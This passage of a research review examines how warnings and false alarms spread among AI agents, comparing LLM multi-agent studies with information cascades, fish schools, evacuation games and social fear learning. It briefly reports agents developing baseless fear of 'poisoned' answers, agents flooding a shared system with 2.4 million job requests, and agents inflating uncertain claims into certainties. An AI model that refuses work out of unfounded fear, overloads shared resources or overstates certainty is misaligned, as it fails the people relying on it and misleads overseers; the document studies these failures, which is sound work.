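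*EAIR* (Ma, Shukla and colleagues, 2026) traced a similar change through simulated office work, using ten models. In one case, a finance manager was personally inclined to support an 18% discount, but the pricing committee had not approved it. Agents summarised the meeting, updated the customer's record and then e-mailed the customer. Of 146 first summaries, 137 misstated how certain something was, while only three misstated whether the company had made a decision. In 38 of 150 runs, the final e-mail wrongly described the discount's approval or submission.

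The doubt therefore disappeared well before most of the false claims appeared. Later agents can correct some of the errors. In 60 of 96 cases where incorrect information entered during a handoff, the system caught it before it reached the customer. These cases involved business records rather than warnings, but "inclined to approve" became "approved" much as "possibly compromised" became "compromised".

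*Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems* (2026) argues that doubt is lost because an agent often has to commit to a decision while still unsure, and then passes on only the decision. If a coordinator turns a tentative warning about a package into the task "Remove the package", the agent that receives the task has no reason to ask how likely the danger was.

### Counting one observation three times

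Relays can also make a warning look stronger by multiplying it. Before any warning, the odds that a package in the example is malicious are 1 to 99. The check flags malicious packages 18 times as often as safe ones, so one warning multiplies the odds by 18, which gives a probability of 15%. If three independent checks all flagged the package, the odds would be

*18 × 18 × 18 / 99 ≈ 59 to 1*

or a probability of 98%. But if two agents merely repeat what the first one found, the probability is still 15%. A receiver that counts their three messages as independent becomes almost certain without any new evidence.

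In this example, the receiver should halt either way, but the mistake matters when the response itself causes a larger loss. Suppose that removing the package from every project causes a loss of 25 units and prevents a loss of 50 if the danger is real, so it is worthwhile only if the danger is more than 50% likely. An agent that counts three messages as three checks will remove the package, although the expected loss from keeping it is only 7.7 units.

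If agent A warns B, B tells C, and C tells A, A may take its own warning as confirmation. *Removal of Data Incest in Multi-agent Social Learning in Social Networks* (2013) calls this kind of double-counting "data incest", a term from research on sensor networks, and explains that it leads to overconfidence.

In *Epistemic Sybil Resistance*, Bara (2026) measured the effect with AI agents that extracted information from invented documents. When reports were combined as if they were independent, the estimated range contained the true value 94% of the time with one report, but only 26% of the time with 32 reports on the same document, because the range had become much too narrow. The problem disappeared when the reports came from 16 different documents.

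Bara also found a correlation of about 0.72 between the errors that repeated runs of an agent made when reading the same document. Under a standard formula, *k* readings with correlation *ρ* are equivalent to *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*ρ*) independent ones, so three readings are equivalent to 1.2 independent readings and 32 to only 1.4. An agent that read the document perfectly would still repeat any error in it.

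Bara proved that copying and genuine confirmation can produce identical reports, so no method that uses only the reports can always tell which occurred. Wording is also a poor guide to the number of sources. When Bara used software to group similar reports, changing how they were written changed the average number of groups by 1.4, while a fourfold change in the true number of sources changed it by only 0.04. A record of where each report came from would help if receivers used it.

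*Copies Are Not Confirmations* (2026) tested models on claims about invented people, which the models could not check against their own knowledge. Two smaller models accepted many more false claims when three outlets carried a report instead of one, even when a note explained that all the reports were reprints of a single story. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the note into account.

Adding reviewers may not help if they see the same evidence. *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel* (2026) found that agents that read the same feed accepted a rumour more than half the time. This held when they decided by majority vote, and when a judge with access to the original material reviewed their conclusions.

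Telling an agent to count each source once can also backfire. In *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026) gave four models six reports from two sources. Each report was right 65% of the time. They varied how much reports from the same source shared errors, told the models how much they did, and calculated the correct answer.

The instruction to count each source once was exactly right when reports from the same source were copies, but it discarded useful evidence when their errors were independent. With independent errors, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol followed the instruction almost perfectly and gave worse answers than without it, because they had already been weighing the evidence almost correctly. Claude Haiku 5.5 also did worse with independent errors, but it did better with copies. Agents that receive ordinary warnings can seldom tell whether the reports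 are copies or have independent errors.

### How one agent's error becomes another's

Most research on how AI agents relay information is about false statements in general. It is relevant to false alarms but does not show how well true warnings survive.

Singh and Pawar (2026), in *The Hallucination Snowball*, planted 346 wrong figures in a chain of four agents that wrote financial reports. In their example, the first agent gives a company's costs as $71.2 billion instead of $63.1 billion. The second calculates an 8.3% increase, the third attributes it to supply problems, and the fourth approves the analysis. GPT-4o flagged 72.0% of the planted errors in the first agent's output but 50.9% in the last agent's. In the final reports, 23.7% of the errors escaped both GPT-4o and a program that compared the figures with the originals.

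Checking early worked much better than checking late. With no checks, 60.7% of the errors survived, compared with 58.4% with a check after the last agent and 16.2% with checks after every handoff. The comparison is biased towards early checks, because the late check could only report errors and no later agent could correct them. But a wrong figure is also easier to recognise before other agents have based conclusions on it. Similarly, a false claim about one package version is easier to check than a later statement that its publisher cannot be trusted.

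*Collective Hallucination in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Jamshidi, 2026) models the spread of false claims mathematically, like an epidemic. In the model, an agent is more likely to adopt a claim if the sender sounds confident or is well placed in the network, and less likely if the two agents disagree. If warnings sound more certain after being relayed, they would therefore spread more easily.

Jamshidi tested six agents on 1,317 general-knowledge questions over five rounds of discussion and estimated a reproduction number for false claims. In an epidemic, this number is the average number of people each patient infects. False claims keep spreading when it is above 1. It was 1.08 overall and 1.21 in networks where a few agents have most of the connections. A defence that checked claims, reduced trust in unreliable agents and sometimes isolated them lowered the overall number to 0.81 and cut the rate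 of false claims from 11.8% to 7.2%.

False claims can outlast their source. In *False Belief Dissemination, Persistence and Mitigation in Multi-Agent Social Networks* (2026), agents could talk to each other, keep private memories and search a shared web. Up to 96.0% accepted a fabricated claim, and some still believed it after the agent that invented it had stopped. Corrections and other measures reduced acceptance from 84.4% to as little as 27.8%, but none eliminated it. An all-clear could therefore fail to undo a false alarm that other agents have already stored in memory.

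Other researchers estimate how much risk an agent inherits from the agents it listens to. Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Before Agents Speak*, use the formula

*h = 1 − (1 − π) × (1 − t₁h₁) × (1 − t₂h₂) × …*

Here *h* is the agent's total risk of producing a false statement, and *π* is its risk without outside influence. The values *h₁*, *h₂* and so on are the risks that each agent it listens to is wrong, and *t₁*, *t₂* and so on are the chances that each one's error gets through to it.

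For example, an agent with a 5% risk of its own might listen to one agent that is wrong 20% of the time and passes on half its errors. Its total risk is then 1 − 0.95 × 0.9, or 14.5%. With three such sources, the formula gives 31%, assuming the sources fail independently. If all three repeat one observation and are wrong together, the risk is about 22%.

The method estimates these risks from the agents' roles, the task and the network before the agents start talking. Given one agent that will fail and one that will not, it assigns the higher risk to the failing agent 84.6% of the time on average. This could help a designer decide which agents to check first, but the researchers tested the method on exam-style questions, not warnings.

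In this formula, listening to another agent can only add risk, but real agents sometimes correct each other. *Estimation of Propagated Risk in LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Ganguly, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2026) therefore estimates separately how an exchange affects the receiver when the sender is right and when it is wrong. This improved the prediction of errors in the final answer by about 0.05 on the same kind of ranking score, which runs from 0 to 1. When agents were arranged in a chain, tracing risk back through several of them added about 0.03. These gains are modest, and the method works only after the agents have finished.

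Agents can also change a correct answer to a wrong one, which for a warning could mean dismissing a real danger. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2026) found that this happens even when an agent reviews its own work. Agents investigated 1,247 security alerts. One method of self-review corrected 16 wrong decisions but reversed 79 correct ones, and another corrected 25 and reversed 132. The agents often reinterpreted the evidence they already had instead of looking for more. No agent relayed these alerts to another, but an agent that tries to improve a warning just by rereading it before passing it on could make the same mistake.

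## Why do groups act on a false alarm or ignore a true one?

Agents also learn about danger by watching what other agents do. If nineteen agents have stopped using a package, the twentieth may stop too, even though its own check found nothing wrong. It may also dismiss a check that flagged the package if the other nineteen are still using it. Either decision can be sensible, since the others may have information it lacks. But if most of the nineteen were copying one another, their behaviour is much weaker evidence than it seems.

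### How a cascade starts

*A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change in Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) showed how a group can act on a false alarm or ignore a true one even if everyone reasons well and nobody panics or wants to fit in. In an informational cascade, each agent does best to follow those before it, whatever its own information suggests. Abhijit Banerjee published a similar theory in the same year.

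Suppose agents decide one after another whether to install a package or halt. The package is equally likely to be malicious or safe, and both mistakes do equal harm. Each agent runs an independent check that is right 70% of the time. The agent can see what earlier agents did, but not what their checks found. It chooses the action more likely to be right, and tosses a coin if both are equally likely to be right.

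The first agent has only its own check, so it halts if the check flags the package. The second agent can therefore infer the first agent's result from its action. If the second agent's own check agrees, it does the same. If not, the two results cancel out and it tosses a coin.

Now suppose the first two agents both halted. The first halt multiplies the odds of danger by 0.7/0.3. The second halt is weaker evidence because it may have come from a coin toss. After one halt, the second agent halts with probability 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.85 if the package is malicious, and 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.65 if it is safe. Together, the two halts give odds of danger of

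*(0.7/0.3) × (0.85/0.65) ≈ 3.05 to 1*

If the third agent's own check passes the package, the odds of danger fall to 1.31 to 1, or a 57% chance. Danger is still more likely than not, so the third agent halts whatever its check found, and the fourth agent learns nothing from that halt. The fourth agent is then in the same position as the third, so it also halts, as does every agent after it. In the same way, two installs at the start lead everyone else to install.

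If the first two agents do different things, the evidence cancels out exactly and the third agent starts afresh. The first two are both right 59.5% of the time (0.7 × 0.85), both wrong 19.5% of the time (0.3 × 0.65), and split 21% of the time. The chance that the group eventually settles on the wrong action is

*0.195 / (0.195 + 0.595) ≈ 24.7%*

A larger group does no better, since it only adds more agents that copy. If the package is safe, about a quarter of groups halt for no reason. If it is malicious, about a quarter install it. The table compares this with two other ways in which 21 agents could decide:

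| How the agents decide | Chance that the group is wrong |
|---|---|
| Each runs its own check, and the majority decides | 2.6% |
| Each runs its own check but also watches those before it | 24.7% |
| All rely on a single check | 30% |

Together, the agents have enough evidence to be right 97% of the time. Most of it goes unused because the agents' actions no longer reveal what their checks found once the cascade has started.

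A cascade can start even more easily when danger is rare. In the registry described earlier, 1% of packages are malicious and an agent should halt if the chance of danger is above 2%. Suppose twenty agents each run an independent check that flags 90% of malicious packages and 5% of safe ones. If the first agent's check passes a package and the agent installs it, the second agent should install it even if its own check flags it, because one pass and one flag together put the chance of danger at only 1.9%. Every later agent is in the same position. A malicious package gets past the first check 10% of the time, and all twenty agents then install it and lose 1,000 units, although about 17 of the other 19 checks would flag it.

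Copying still makes sense for these agents on average. The group loses about 1.4 units per package if its members watch one another and about 2.2 if each follows only its own check, because watching prevents many needless halts. But when the group misses a malicious package, it often loses everything at once.

### What breaks a cascade?

Bikhchandani and colleagues use cascades to explain why mass behaviour can be fragile. However many agents join a cascade, the only evidence behind it is what the first few did. Suppose two agents halt, a thousand more follow them, and someone then posts the result of a better test, which is right 90% of the time and finds the package safe. The odds of danger fall from 3.05 to 0.34 to 1. Even an agent whose own check flagged the package would now put the odds at 0.79 to 1, so it and every agent after it would install the package.

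That reversal depends on agents knowing how little evidence there was. An agent that mistakes a thousand halts for a thousand separate findings would dismiss the new test.

Weaker evidence can also help. If someone posts that one more ordinary check passed the package, the odds of danger fall to 1.31 to 1. The next agent then installs if its own check passed and halts if it didn't, so the others can again infer its result from its action.

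A cascade also occurs only when agents can see one another's actions but not the reasons for them. If every agent posted the result of its check, the tenth agent would have ten results to weigh. Posting even a probability would help, because otherwise an agent that halts at 57% looks the same as one that halts at 99%. A single agent with much better evidence than the rest would act on that evidence and break the cascade.

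Agents could also decide before they look at what others have done. If the first eleven do this and everyone after them follows their majority, the group is wrong only 7.8% of the time. The eleven can't learn from one another, but copying would have raised their accuracy by at most about five percentage points. Delay is a more serious drawback if later agents have to wait for all eleven.

The 25% figure comes from a mathematical model, and real agents don't calculate odds this way. But animals and people face the same problem, and researchers have measured what happens when one individual becomes frightened in front of others.

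### Startle waves in schools of fish

*A brief natural history of misinformation* (Kong, Gallart and colleagues, 2025) finds that animals and other organisms widely pass on and use misleading information. Some of the most detailed measurements of how false alarms spread come from golden shiners, small freshwater fish that swim in tight schools and dart away when startled.

Rosenthal, Twomey and colleagues (2015), in *Revealing the hidden networks of interaction in mobile animal groups*, filmed schools of about 150 shiners and analysed 138 startles that had no apparent cause. Any one fish startles like this only about once every 3.3 hours, but its neighbours may copy it, and their neighbours may then copy them. The wave can travel about twice as fast as a shiner can swim. Some waves spread widely and others quickly die out. The researchers also startled fish on purpose and found no sign that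 other fish responded differently to a startle with a real cause.

A shiner is more likely to startle when a larger fraction of the neighbours it can see have startled. If two neighbours startle, a fish at the edge of the school that sees five others has seen 40% of them startle, while a fish in the middle that sees twenty has seen 10%. Calm neighbours therefore make a false alarm less likely to spread, and startles spread more easily from the front and sides of a school than from its centre.

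Waves of startled fish grow larger when the group senses danger. In *Individual and collective encoding of risk in animal groups* (2019), Sosna, Twomey and colleagues sprayed groups of 40 shiners with a substance that fish release when a predator tears their skin. The fish then startled more often, and each wave included about one more fish on average. They also moved about 2 centimetres closer to their nearest neighbours.

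The researchers found little evidence for their hypothesis that frightened fish also react more readily to one another. A fish was about as likely as before to copy a neighbour at a given distance, and the closer spacing was enough to explain the larger waves. On the third exposure to the substance, the fish still startled more often but no longer bunched together, and the waves were no larger than usual. A group can therefore become more alarmed without any change in how its members judge an alarm, because they are better placed to notice one another.

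### What damping costs

Suppose each startled fish sets off *b* others on average. Ignoring the limited size of the school, one startle then leads to a total of

*1 + b + b² + … = 1 / (1 − b)*

startles. The total is 2 if *b* is 0.5 and 10 if *b* is 0.9. If *b* is 1 or more, the wave can keep growing until it runs out of fish.

In *Subcritical escape waves in schooling fish*, Poel, Daniels and colleagues (2021) used a computer model to work out how close real schools are to the critical point, where *b* reaches 1. They took the positions of Sosna's fish, moved them closer together or further apart, and simulated the resulting waves. Both the calm and the alarmed schools were below the critical point, so waves stayed local on average, but the alarmed schools were closer to it.

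Damping also weakens true alarms, because shiners react to real and false startles alike. But several fish may notice a real predator independently, which can distinguish it from a false alarm. If each startle triggers an average of 0.5 more (*b* = 0.5), a false alarm by one fish leads to 2 startles in total, and a predator that three fish notice leads to 6. In a school of 40, the other 34 don't react. At a higher *b*, more of them would escape, but each false alarm would also disturb more of the school.

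Poel and colleagues simulated this trade-off in fish facing a predator so well hidden that only a tenth of those able to see it recognised it in time. Fish that pack together react more strongly to one another but block each other's view. The simulated fish did best about two body lengths apart when predators were rare or false alarms frequent. When predators were common, they did best at or beyond the critical point, packed about as tightly as their bodies allowed. Fish in real schools were 1.23 body lengths apart when calm and 0.68 when alarmed. This is consistent with fish accepting more false alarms when danger is likelier, but the researchers assumed how harmful each kind of error was, and the experiment with real fish involved no predator.

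A true alarm can reach a whole group even when few members detect the threat. *Initiation and spread of escape waves within animal groups* (2014) describes simulated attacks on schools of fish. A small percentage of the fish detected the attack, and in most trials the escape wave passed through the whole group.

A warning can also fail because a few individuals don't react. In *Parasite infection disrupts escape behaviours in fish shoals*, Demandt, Praetz and colleagues (2020) put three groups of four sticklebacks side by side behind glass and struck at the first group with an artificial bird's head. The other two groups could not see the bird. In half the trials, the fish in the middle group carried a tapeworm that makes sticklebacks bolder, which helps the worm get eaten by a bird.

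When the middle group was healthy, the alarm passed through all three groups and the fish stayed in shelter afterwards. When the middle group was infected, the third group was more likely to remain in open water, although its own members were healthy. They had seen four fish carry on as normal, much as a receiver might see a coordinator ignore a warning. The effect on the third group was modest, and the depth to which its members fled did not differ significantly between the two cases.

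### Reef fish that become harder to scare

For *Wild animals suppress the spread of socially transmitted misinformation* (2023), Fahimipour, Gil and colleagues set up cameras over feeding grounds on a coral reef in French Polynesia. With no predator around, a fish fled every 7.7 minutes on average, often to escape an aggressive neighbour. That was no reason for the others to flee, and in most cases none of them did.

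Crowding made surprisingly little difference. As the number of fish nearby changed, the amount of movement each one saw varied more than tenfold, yet the size of the escape waves did not. Fahimipour and colleagues tested several rules that a fish might use, such as adding up the movement of its neighbours or averaging it, and none of these predicted which fish would flee. A rule that adjusts for recent experience did much better:

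*response = u / (γ + m)*

Here *u* is the movement a fish sees now, *m* is its fading memory of recent movement, and *γ* is a constant that keeps the fish from overreacting when everything has been still. A larger response makes the fish more likely to flee. Suppose *γ* is 1 and a neighbour's dash gives a *u* of 6. After a quiet spell, with *m* at 0, the response is 6. If a run of false alarms has raised *m* to 5, the same dash produces a response of only 1. In simulations, fish that followed this rule rarely fled from false alarms, however frequent the alarms became. Fish that reacted to any startled neighbour, or to the fraction of neighbours that had startled, fled almost every time once false alarms were frequent enough.

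This is a form of habituation, and it doesn't require knowing who raised earlier alarms, which suits a reef, where fish come and go too quickly to learn which neighbours are reliable. The habituation also wears off, because *m* fades when things calm down.

The fish would probably respond more slowly to a real predator that arrives during a busy period. In the example, they would need to see six times as much movement to react as strongly as before. As a predator approaches at a steady speed, it appears to grow at a rate roughly proportional to one over the square of its distance. A fish that would have fled when the predator was 1 metre away would therefore wait until it was about 41 centimetres away, leaving less than half as much time to escape. Fahimipour and colleagues did not measure this delay in real fish.

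People who design warning systems face a similar choice. *The case against efficiency* (Garland, Bak-Coleman and colleagues, 2026) describes how Nextdoor, a social network for neighbours, changed its form for reporting suspicious people in 2016. Users had to answer questions about what the person was doing, and could not continue if the only detail they gave about the person's appearance was race. The company found that racial profiling fell by 75%, but 50% more users abandoned their reports. Some of those reports were presumably worth making, but it is hard to judge how many because the company never published the study.

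### People who reassure each other

Groups of people can spread reassurance faster than warnings. In *Collective communication and behaviour in response to uncertain 'Danger' in network experiments* (Shirado, Crawford and Christakis, 2020), 2,480 people recruited online played a game in 108 groups of 10 to 60. Each player started with $2 and could pay $1 to evacuate at any time. The game ended without notice after 75 seconds. In half the groups, a disaster then struck, and anyone who had not evacuated lost everything. Players who avoided disaster earned an extra 10 cents for every other player who made the right choice, so they had a reason to help one another.

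One player in each group, the informant, knew from the start whether a disaster was coming. Every player had four neighbours and could show them a "safe" or "danger" signal, which lasted five seconds. The informant's neighbours knew who the informant was, and everyone else knew only that somebody had accurate information. Players who evacuated could no longer send signals, and their neighbours were not told that they had left. Another 168 people played alone.

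Of the 152 people who played alone without inside information, 65 (43%) evacuated. People in groups evacuated less often when no disaster was coming, which saved them money. But they also tended to evacuate less often when one was coming, even though an informant was trying to warn them. No type of group did better than people playing alone, and only some of the smaller groups did about as well.

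"Safe" signals spread faster than "danger" signals, whether or not they were true. In groups of 20 that were about to suffer a disaster, about 40% of players were showing a "safe" signal within ten seconds. Each "danger" signal influenced the people who saw it more than each "safe" signal did, but there were too few "danger" signals to outweigh the "safe" ones.

Most players had no information, but many of them sent signals anyway. In discussions after extra sessions of the game, some said they had taken silence as good news and told their neighbours that all was well. They had confused "I could not check" with "I checked and found no warning", and passed the mistake on. A player could therefore be copying people who had no evidence, whereas the first agents in the cascade model have evidence of their own.

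Each "safe" signal from a neighbour reduced a player's rate of evacuating to about 60% of what it would otherwise have been. These effects multiply in the study's statistical model, so "safe" signals from three neighbours would reduce the rate to about 22%. A player with one neighbour who knew the truth and three who were guessing could easily stay too long.

To make sure they were heard, some informants sent a warning, paused and sent it again. This made matters worse, because neighbours who knew they were informants took it as a sign of doubt. Other players sent a "danger" signal and then waited to see whether anyone copied it before leaving. In groups of 20, players who evacuated took about 30 to 32 seconds on average, compared with 23 seconds for people playing alone.

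When a disaster struck, everyone in a group of 20 could have earned $2.90 by evacuating in time, but they earned $0.47 on average. Shirado and colleagues attribute the $2.43 difference to poor communication. Groups made fewer mistakes overall than people playing alone because they avoided many needless evacuations, but this didn't help them when the disaster was real.

In groups of 20 players facing a disaster, evacuation also spread better when a player's neighbours were connected to one another. Rosenthal and colleagues found the same pattern in fish. People give something up by leaving, so they often want a second warning before they act, and neighbours who are connected to one another are more likely to provide one.

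In further experiments with 1,280 people, players could keep signalling after they evacuated, or their neighbours could see that they had gone. Overall, people in these groups were still less likely to evacuate than people playing alone.

### When one agent knows better

Groups of AI agents can also fail to act on what one member knows. In an Anthropic test, each group discussed a choice between two options, such as whom to hire or which property to buy, and then voted. Only one agent knew each decisive fact. Groups usually chose the worse option unless they ran on Claude Mythos 5.

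A simple example shows how the facts that everyone knows can outweigh a decisive one. Suppose four agents are deciding whether to release some software. The facts they all know favour release by 8 to 1. One agent has also found a flaw that points the other way by 50 to 1. Taken together, the evidence is about 6 to 1 against release. But if that agent treats the other three's opinions as separate evidence, the odds seem to be

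*8 × 8 × 8 / 50 ≈ 10 to 1*

in favour of release. It might then decide that its own finding can't be very important and never mention it. If it does speak up, the others may make the same mistake, and in a vote it loses three to one.

When one agent holds the decisive fact, it has to recognise the fact's importance and say so, and the others have to trust that fact over the apparent consensus. Anthropic found that more capable models did better at this. Anthropic also notes that every model it tested understood in principle that a consensus is not necessarily evidence, but the models often failed to act on this unless someone prompted them to.

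None of these choices involved an urgent danger, so the test does not show how often a group would overrule a warning. An agent might argue more forcefully if it had found malware than if it knew something about a job candidate. But the human players who knew a disaster was coming also had strong reason to argue forcefully, and their groups still did badly.

### Copies that make the same mistake

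Agents running on the same model can agree on a mistake that each made independently. Anthropic calls its agents "low variance", meaning that they often do the same thing where different people would do different things. In one experiment, 30 agents on the same model started building a game at the same time, and 18 of them gave their separate lines of work the same name, "mvp-game-loop". In a writing workshop with no set subject, several agents in several runs titled their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission".

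Agents sometimes make the same choices as one another, which can be harmless but can also hurt the group. When Anthropic asked a group of agents to each create something impressive, over half built one of two kinds of program. Those working on similar projects ran into similar problems, although they could have told one another about them. In a game that rewarded cooperation over many rounds, all the agents chose the same strategy and betrayed one another at the same moment, which ruined their scores.

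When agents all read the same evidence in the same way, their agreement can look like a cascade. Twenty agents might halt over a safe package because the first two did, or because all twenty misread the same line of code. Hiding the agents' decisions from one another prevents a cascade but doesn't correct a shared misreading. Running them separately would help to show which has happened, since agents that misread the code will still halt.

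Even partial overlap in how copies read the evidence makes their majority much less reliable. Suppose 21 copies, each right 70% of the time, read the evidence identically for half of all packages and independently for the other half. Their majority would be wrong 16% of the time, compared with 2.6% if they always read it independently. Adding more copies would hardly help, because their shared errors would remain.

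Animals also differ in how easily they startle. Poel and colleagues' model gives each fish its own threshold, from zero to twice the average, so a startle may spread to a few sensitive fish and then stop. Copies of an AI agent with the same instructions are likely to have nearly the same threshold. Suppose each of twenty agents halts after seeing three others halt. If two agents halt on false alarms, no others follow, but if a third does, all the rest halt. An operator who tested the group with only two false alarms would wrongly conclude that it was robust.

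When many agents respond to a warning in the same way, they can do harm even if the warning is true. Anthropic had agents share a system that could run only a limited number of jobs, and the agents flooded it with programs that tried to submit their jobs 30 times a second. In one run, they made 2.4 million requests and the system accepted 117. A warning that sends a thousand agents to the same scanner or replacement package could cause a similar jam.

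Agents in ordinary use will probably vary more than those in Anthropic's experiments, because they have different histories and often run on different models. But thousands of copies of a popular model may still run with similar instructions, and a shared warning would give them all the same new information at once.

Anthropic's experiments measured whether agents make the same choices, not whether one agent's refusal or halt makes others stop. The baseless fear of "poisoned" answers among the agents that attacked Hugging Face is closer to real over-caution. Those agents could have convinced one another through their message board, but they were also similar agents facing the same test. It is hard to tell how much the fear spread between them and how much they developed it separately without knowing what each would have concluded alone.

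## How do groups learn to fear something harmless?

A wave of startled fish soon dies out, but a fear that animals learn from one another can last for years. In a typical conditioning experiment, a light comes on just before an electric shock, and the animal learns to fear the light. In social fear learning, another animal's alarm takes the place of the shock. *Learning via instructions about observations* traces this research to experiments with rhesus monkeys and notes that many later studies have found the same effect in people and other animals. Social learning lets an animal learn about a real danger without getting hurt, but it also teaches the animal to fear something harmless when the other animal is mistaken.

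### Fear without injury

Mineka and Cook let monkeys watch others react fearfully to a snake. A single session was enough to make the observers afraid of snakes, and the more frightened the first monkey was, the more frightened the observer tended to be. In another experiment, observers that could see the frightened monkey but not the snake were distressed only in the first session, while those that could see the snake stayed afraid. Another's fear therefore seems to have a lasting effect mainly when the learner can connect it with something. Similarly, a post that names a package gives other agents something specific to avoid, but an agent that halts without explanation does not.

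The object of the fear can be harmless. Many birds mob predators, gathering around them to harass them. In *Cultural transmission of enemy recognition* (1978), Curio, Ernst and Vieth let captive blackbirds see another blackbird mobbing while an unfamiliar, harmless bird was in view. The observers began to mob the harmless bird, and continued when they later met it without the other blackbird. The habit could pass along a chain of at least six blackbirds. A fear of one kind of bird has few details to lose, unlike a relayed text, which loses many within a few steps.

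Learners can come to fear something harmless without seeing a frightened companion. Potvin, Ratnayake and colleagues (2018), in *Birds Learn Socially to Recognize Heterospecific Alarm Calls by Acoustic Association*, played unfamiliar sounds to 16 wild superb fairy-wrens, which are small Australian songbirds. One sound, such as a computer-made buzz, came with a chorus of familiar alarm calls but never with a predator. After 10 to 12 playbacks over two or three days, the birds fled from that sound 79% of the time, compared with 28% for another unfamiliar sound that they had not heard with alarm calls. The response was just as strong a week later. A bird might then learn to fear yet another sound because it comes with the first. Similarly, agents could come to suspect a package merely because it appears in the same post as a malicious one.

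A fear can also outlast a danger that was once real. In *Social learning spreads knowledge about dangerous humans among American crows*, researchers wore a distinctive mask while trapping 7 to 15 crows at each of five sites near Seattle, then released them. These crows later scolded people who wore the mask, and so did crows that had not been caught. Some of the uncaught crows had probably watched the trapping, but *The Role of Animal Cognition in Human-Wildlife Interactions* reports that the number of scolding crows grew over time and included lone birds that had never been trapped, which suggests that crows learned from one another. Five years after the trapping, crows still scolded that mask more than a neutral one. Their warning was out of date by then, as a ban on a software package is after its publisher has removed the malicious code.

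### Why a false fear lasts

An animal that avoids something does not find out that it is safe. Goumas, Boogert and colleagues (2022), in *Predator or provider?*, simulated animals that meet people, some of whom are dangerous, some harmless and some generous with food. An animal flees from each person with probability *P*. If it stays, it changes *P* to

*(1 − W) × P + W × L*

where *L* is 1 if the person was dangerous and 0 if not, and *W* is how much the animal learns from one meeting. If it flees, it learns nothing and *P* stays the same.

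Suppose *P* starts at 0.5, and the first person the animal stays for is dangerous. A slow learner, with a *W* of 0.1, then flees 55% of the time, so it will soon stay for somebody else. A fast learner, with a *W* of 0.9, flees 95% of the time. One harmless meeting would lower that to 9.5%, but on average the animal will flee from 19 people before it stays for one. In the simulations, fast learners did well where most people were dangerous, but elsewhere they often avoided people they would have gained from meeting. They did this less when they could watch others' harmless meetings, so social learning can correct a false fear as well as spread it.

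A group of AI agents can get stuck in the same way. Suppose a false warning leads 20 agents to avoid a safe package, and each tests it anyway with a probability of 1% a week. The probability that at least one agent tests it in a given week is

*1 − 0.99^20 ≈ 18.2%*

The first test therefore comes after 1/0.182, or about 5.5 weeks, on average. There is a 9% chance that nobody has tested the package after 12 weeks. The wait can be much longer if the agents all think alike or do not share what they find:

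| What the agents do | Average time until the ban ends |
|---|---|
| Each decides independently, and the first to test the package tells the others | 5.5 weeks |
| All 20 make the same decision each week | 100 weeks |
| Each decides independently but tells nobody | 358 weeks for the last agent |
| No agent ever tests the package | Never |

Copies of one model could face the 100-week wait because, if they all find the warning equally convincing, they may all test the package in the same week or not at all. The test also has to be able to give a different result. An agent that repeats the scan that caused the false alarm will probably get the same false alarm.

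An agent may also have good reason to leave the test to another agent, even when the group would benefit from it. After the original warning in the package example, the chance that the package is malicious is 15.4%, so an agent that installs it to find out loses 7.7 units on average. Suppose each agent needs the package once a week and loses 1 unit whenever it does without. An agent that considers only its own work would need about nine weeks to recover the 7.7 units, and many agents don't work on one project for that long. The group, however, loses 20 units a week from the ban if the package is safe, so a single test would on average make up for the expected loss within a week.

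### When avoidance seems to work

People who avoid an imaginary danger may feel that their caution has protected them. Karolinska Institutet's *Psychological explanation to how traditions are created* (2015) describes four experiments by Björn Lindström and Andreas Olsson, with 120 participants in all. In the first, people chose between two pictures 20 times, believing that a wrong choice would give them an electric shock, though neither picture did. Before choosing, they watched a video of someone who picked picture A every time, but did not see what happened to that person. They then picked A themselves more than 95% of the time.

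The threat of a shock seems to have made people copy. Other participants, who hoped to win cinema tickets instead, followed the video only 60% of the time, not much above chance. When the researchers gave shocks arbitrarily, participants followed it less than 70% of the time. Olsson interprets this as people being more willing to break with a pattern once they see that copying it doesn't protect them.

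In the last experiment, each new group of participants watched choices made by someone from the previous group. After five generations, people still picked A 95% of the time, although no one had ever received a shock for picking B.

Lindström and Olsson's *Mechanisms of social avoidance learning* (2015) attributes such fears to two tendencies. People who feel threatened copy others, and they find escaping an expected punishment rewarding in itself. Someone who picks option A and gets no shock therefore feels that A was the right choice, although option B would have been just as safe. In a computer simulation, these two tendencies were enough to create and maintain traditions even when nobody was ever punished. Similarly, AI agents that ban a software package and suffer no break-in might conclude that the ban is working.

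Avoidance was unusually easy in the experiments because participants gave up nothing by picking A. People might test a false belief sooner if obeying it were a burden. A package ban is closer to the experiments when the package has a good substitute than when every project needs it, so the needless bans that last longest may be the ones that do the least harm each week.

### Animals that are harder to fool

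Animals do not learn every fear they see. Cook and Mineka (1989), in *Observational Conditioning of Fear to Fear-Relevant Versus Fear-Irrelevant Stimuli in Rhesus Monkeys*, edited videotapes so that frightened monkeys seemed to be reacting to different objects. Observers learned to fear toy snakes and a toy crocodile, but not flowers or a toy rabbit. Curio's blackbirds also learned to mob an unfamiliar bird more quickly than an artificial object. This selectivity prevents some absurd fears, but it depends on what looks dangerous, so monkeys can still learn to fear a harmless toy snake. It would offer less protection against false warnings about software, because safe and malicious packages often look alike.

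Seeing others stay calm can protect an animal from a later false alarm. *How observing others influences the subsequent acquisition of fear of bodily sensations* describes an experiment in which Mineka and Cook let monkeys watch another monkey behave calmly around snakes. These monkeys developed little or no fear when they later saw a monkey react fearfully to a snake. Agents might be similarly hard to alarm if they could see which projects had used a package without trouble, but a board that shows only warnings does not include this information.

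Some traditions fade without anyone trying to correct them. In *Social learning of escape routes in zebrafish*, researchers trained fish to escape from a moving net by one of two equally good routes. Untrained fish that swam with them learned to escape faster and to prefer the same route. Those fish then taught others, and so on for three generations. The faster escapes persisted, but the preference for one route slowly disappeared.

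Guppies can keep up a wasteful habit. *Predation selection impacts social information use in guppies (Poecilia reticulata)* (Vila-Pouca, De Waele and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier experiment in which researchers trained guppies to take a long route to food, then gradually replaced them with untrained fish. The group still took the long route after all the original fish had gone. Its new members were also slower to learn the short route than fish that had never had anyone to copy.

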